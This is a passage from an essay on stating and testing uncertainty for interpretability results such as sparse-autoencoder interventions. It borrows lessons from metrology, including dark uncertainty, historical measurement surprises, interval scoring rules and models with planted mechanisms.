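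*Case Study* concludes that an SAE partly creates the objects it measures. Naming a feature "deception" implies that the model has a concept of deception, but the evidence may show only that a direction is active on texts people call deceptive. On this view, asking for the uncertainty of "the Digital feature" is like asking for the exact position of a border that two maps draw differently.

The objection is correct about features, but the effect of an intervention does not require a true feature. If researchers subtract a specified vector $v_i$ from the activations $h_i$ on each prompt, the average fall in the logit is

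$$Y(v) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z(h_i)-z(h_i-v_i)\big]$$

Once the layers, prompts and treatment of attention are fixed, this quantity has one value for any choice of vectors, including random ones. The dictionary is only a source of vectors to try. Claims about a typical dictionary are also safe, because the average of $Y$ over many training runs exists even if none of the runs found the "real" features.

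The objection does affect one line of the budget, the correction for the hidden part, which assumes that a definite amount of the "Digital" mechanism is in the error nodes. If the mechanism has no definite boundary, the size of the correction is undefined. Researchers can avoid this by defining the hidden part by a procedure, for instance as the extra fall when they swap in error vectors from a "National" prompt. Otherwise they should leave the hidden part out of the claim and give the narrower result, 2.00 ± 1.02.

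### How often stated uncertainties are too small

In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter counted a new result as a surprise if it differed from the old result by more than 2.3 of the old standard uncertainties. They found that between about 10% and 40% of new results were surprises, compared with the 2% or so expected if the old uncertainties were right.

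The 2% benchmark is slightly too strict because it ignores errors in the new result. If the new measurement is as uncertain as the old one, the standard deviation of their difference is $\sqrt2$ times that of either measurement, and about 10% of results with correctly stated uncertainties would count as surprises. If the new measurement is twice as precise as the old one, 4% would. But later measurements were often more precise, and this effect could not produce a rate near 40%.

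Some of the errors came from a single faulty input. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Agreement between studies was not a reliable safeguard. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well before 1973, but more accurate later ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Interpretability teams that use the same dictionary could likewise agree on a wrong result.

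Chemists call the missing part dark uncertainty. In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) compared uncertainties calculated by the GUM's approach with the spread of results between laboratories, and found that the calculated values were generally much smaller. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012), a brief that Thompson and Ellison also drafted, gives an example in which laboratories measured lead in tuna. Their stated uncertainties implied a standard deviation between laboratories of 0.031 parts per million, but the actual figure was 0.122, about four times as large.

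Some chemists build an uncertainty from a detailed list of causes, while others prefer to repeat the whole procedure in different laboratories. In one study, the spread between laboratories tended to be 1.5 to 2 times the uncertainty calculated from the list. Repetition captures effects nobody has thought of, but it misses any bias in the method that all the laboratories share. For attribution graphs, the hidden part is a bias of this kind, so repetition would miss it.

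If the "Digital" budget understated its uncertainty by a factor of two, the chance of meeting the requirement of 1.5 would be about 80%, not 95%. This is the best argument against relying on a single figure, since a precise-looking range can lead people to make a decision that a list of separate weaknesses would have delayed. Thompson (2014) complains in *A new focus for quality in chemical measurement* that too much emphasis on one approach to uncertainty has become counterproductive in chemistry.

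Still, people discovered these failures because the laboratories had stated uncertainties that later results could contradict. A verdict of "weak" or a description of a striking feature is much harder to prove wrong. Some forecasters, such as meteorologists predicting rain, also give well-calibrated probabilities. Hammitt and Shlyakhter credit the meteorologists' experience with many similar forecasts and rapid feedback.

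### Testing the ranges

Interpretability researchers could get feedback as quickly as meteorologists do, because many interventions take only milliseconds to run. Organisers could measure the effects of a set of interventions on the original model and withhold the results. Teams would receive the dictionary and a full definition of each intervention, and state a 95% range for its effect.

If a team's uncertainties are the right size, about two of 40 independent interventions should have effects outside its ranges. If the uncertainties are half as large as they should be, about 13 will. A test of this size could detect errors as large as those chemists found. Organisers would need to spread the interventions over several models and dictionaries, because interventions that share one dictionary's biases are not independent.

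A team could pass by stating absurdly wide ranges, so the score should also penalise width. A common score for a 95% range from $l$ to $u$, when the actual value is $y$, is

$$(u-l) + 40\,\max(0,\,l-y) + 40\,\max(0,\,y-u)$$

Lower scores are better. If the actual fall is 2.5, the range from 1.31 to 3.59 scores 2.28. The range from 1.6 to 2.4 is narrower but scores 4.8, because 2.5 is 0.1 above its upper end.

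In a different test, independent teams would choose their own dictionaries and groupings and estimate the same effect. Laboratories run similar comparisons to check each other's uncertainties. Wright, Toman and colleagues warn in *Transfer Standard Uncertainty Can Cause Inconclusive Inter-Laboratory Comparisons* that uncertainty in the object laboratories pass around can prevent a clear result. Interpretability has an advantage here because every team can have an exact copy of the model.

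Suppose three teams report falls of 1.8, 2.4 and 3.3, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.2. If we assume that all three are unbiased estimates of one value, their average is 2.5 with a standard uncertainty of $0.2/\sqrt3$, or 0.12. But the results have a standard deviation of 0.75, far more than 0.2. A random effects model attributes the excess to dark uncertainty:

$$u_{\text{dark}}=\sqrt{0.75^2-0.2^2}\approx 0.73, \qquad u(\bar y)=\frac{0.75}{\sqrt3}\approx 0.44$$

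The average is then almost four times as uncertain. Dixson and colleagues found a similar gap when they combined three methods of measuring chip lines about 13 nanometres wide. The random effects model gave an uncertainty of ±0.8 nanometres at 95% coverage. Assuming a common value understated the uncertainty by up to a factor of five.

Neither test would reveal a bad guess about the hidden part. To detect one, organisers need models with a planted mechanism, such as the compiled programs that Erramilli used. Teams would see the weights but not the program, and would state ranges for the effect of removing the whole mechanism. The organisers would already know the true effect.

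Success on planted mechanisms might not carry over to ordinary language models. The Analytical Methods Committee describes the same difficulty in chemistry, where laboratories often estimate their precision on finely ground, well-mixed test materials and then do worse on routine samples. Compiled programs are also unusually clean test material, so organisers should also plant mechanisms in models trained on ordinary text.
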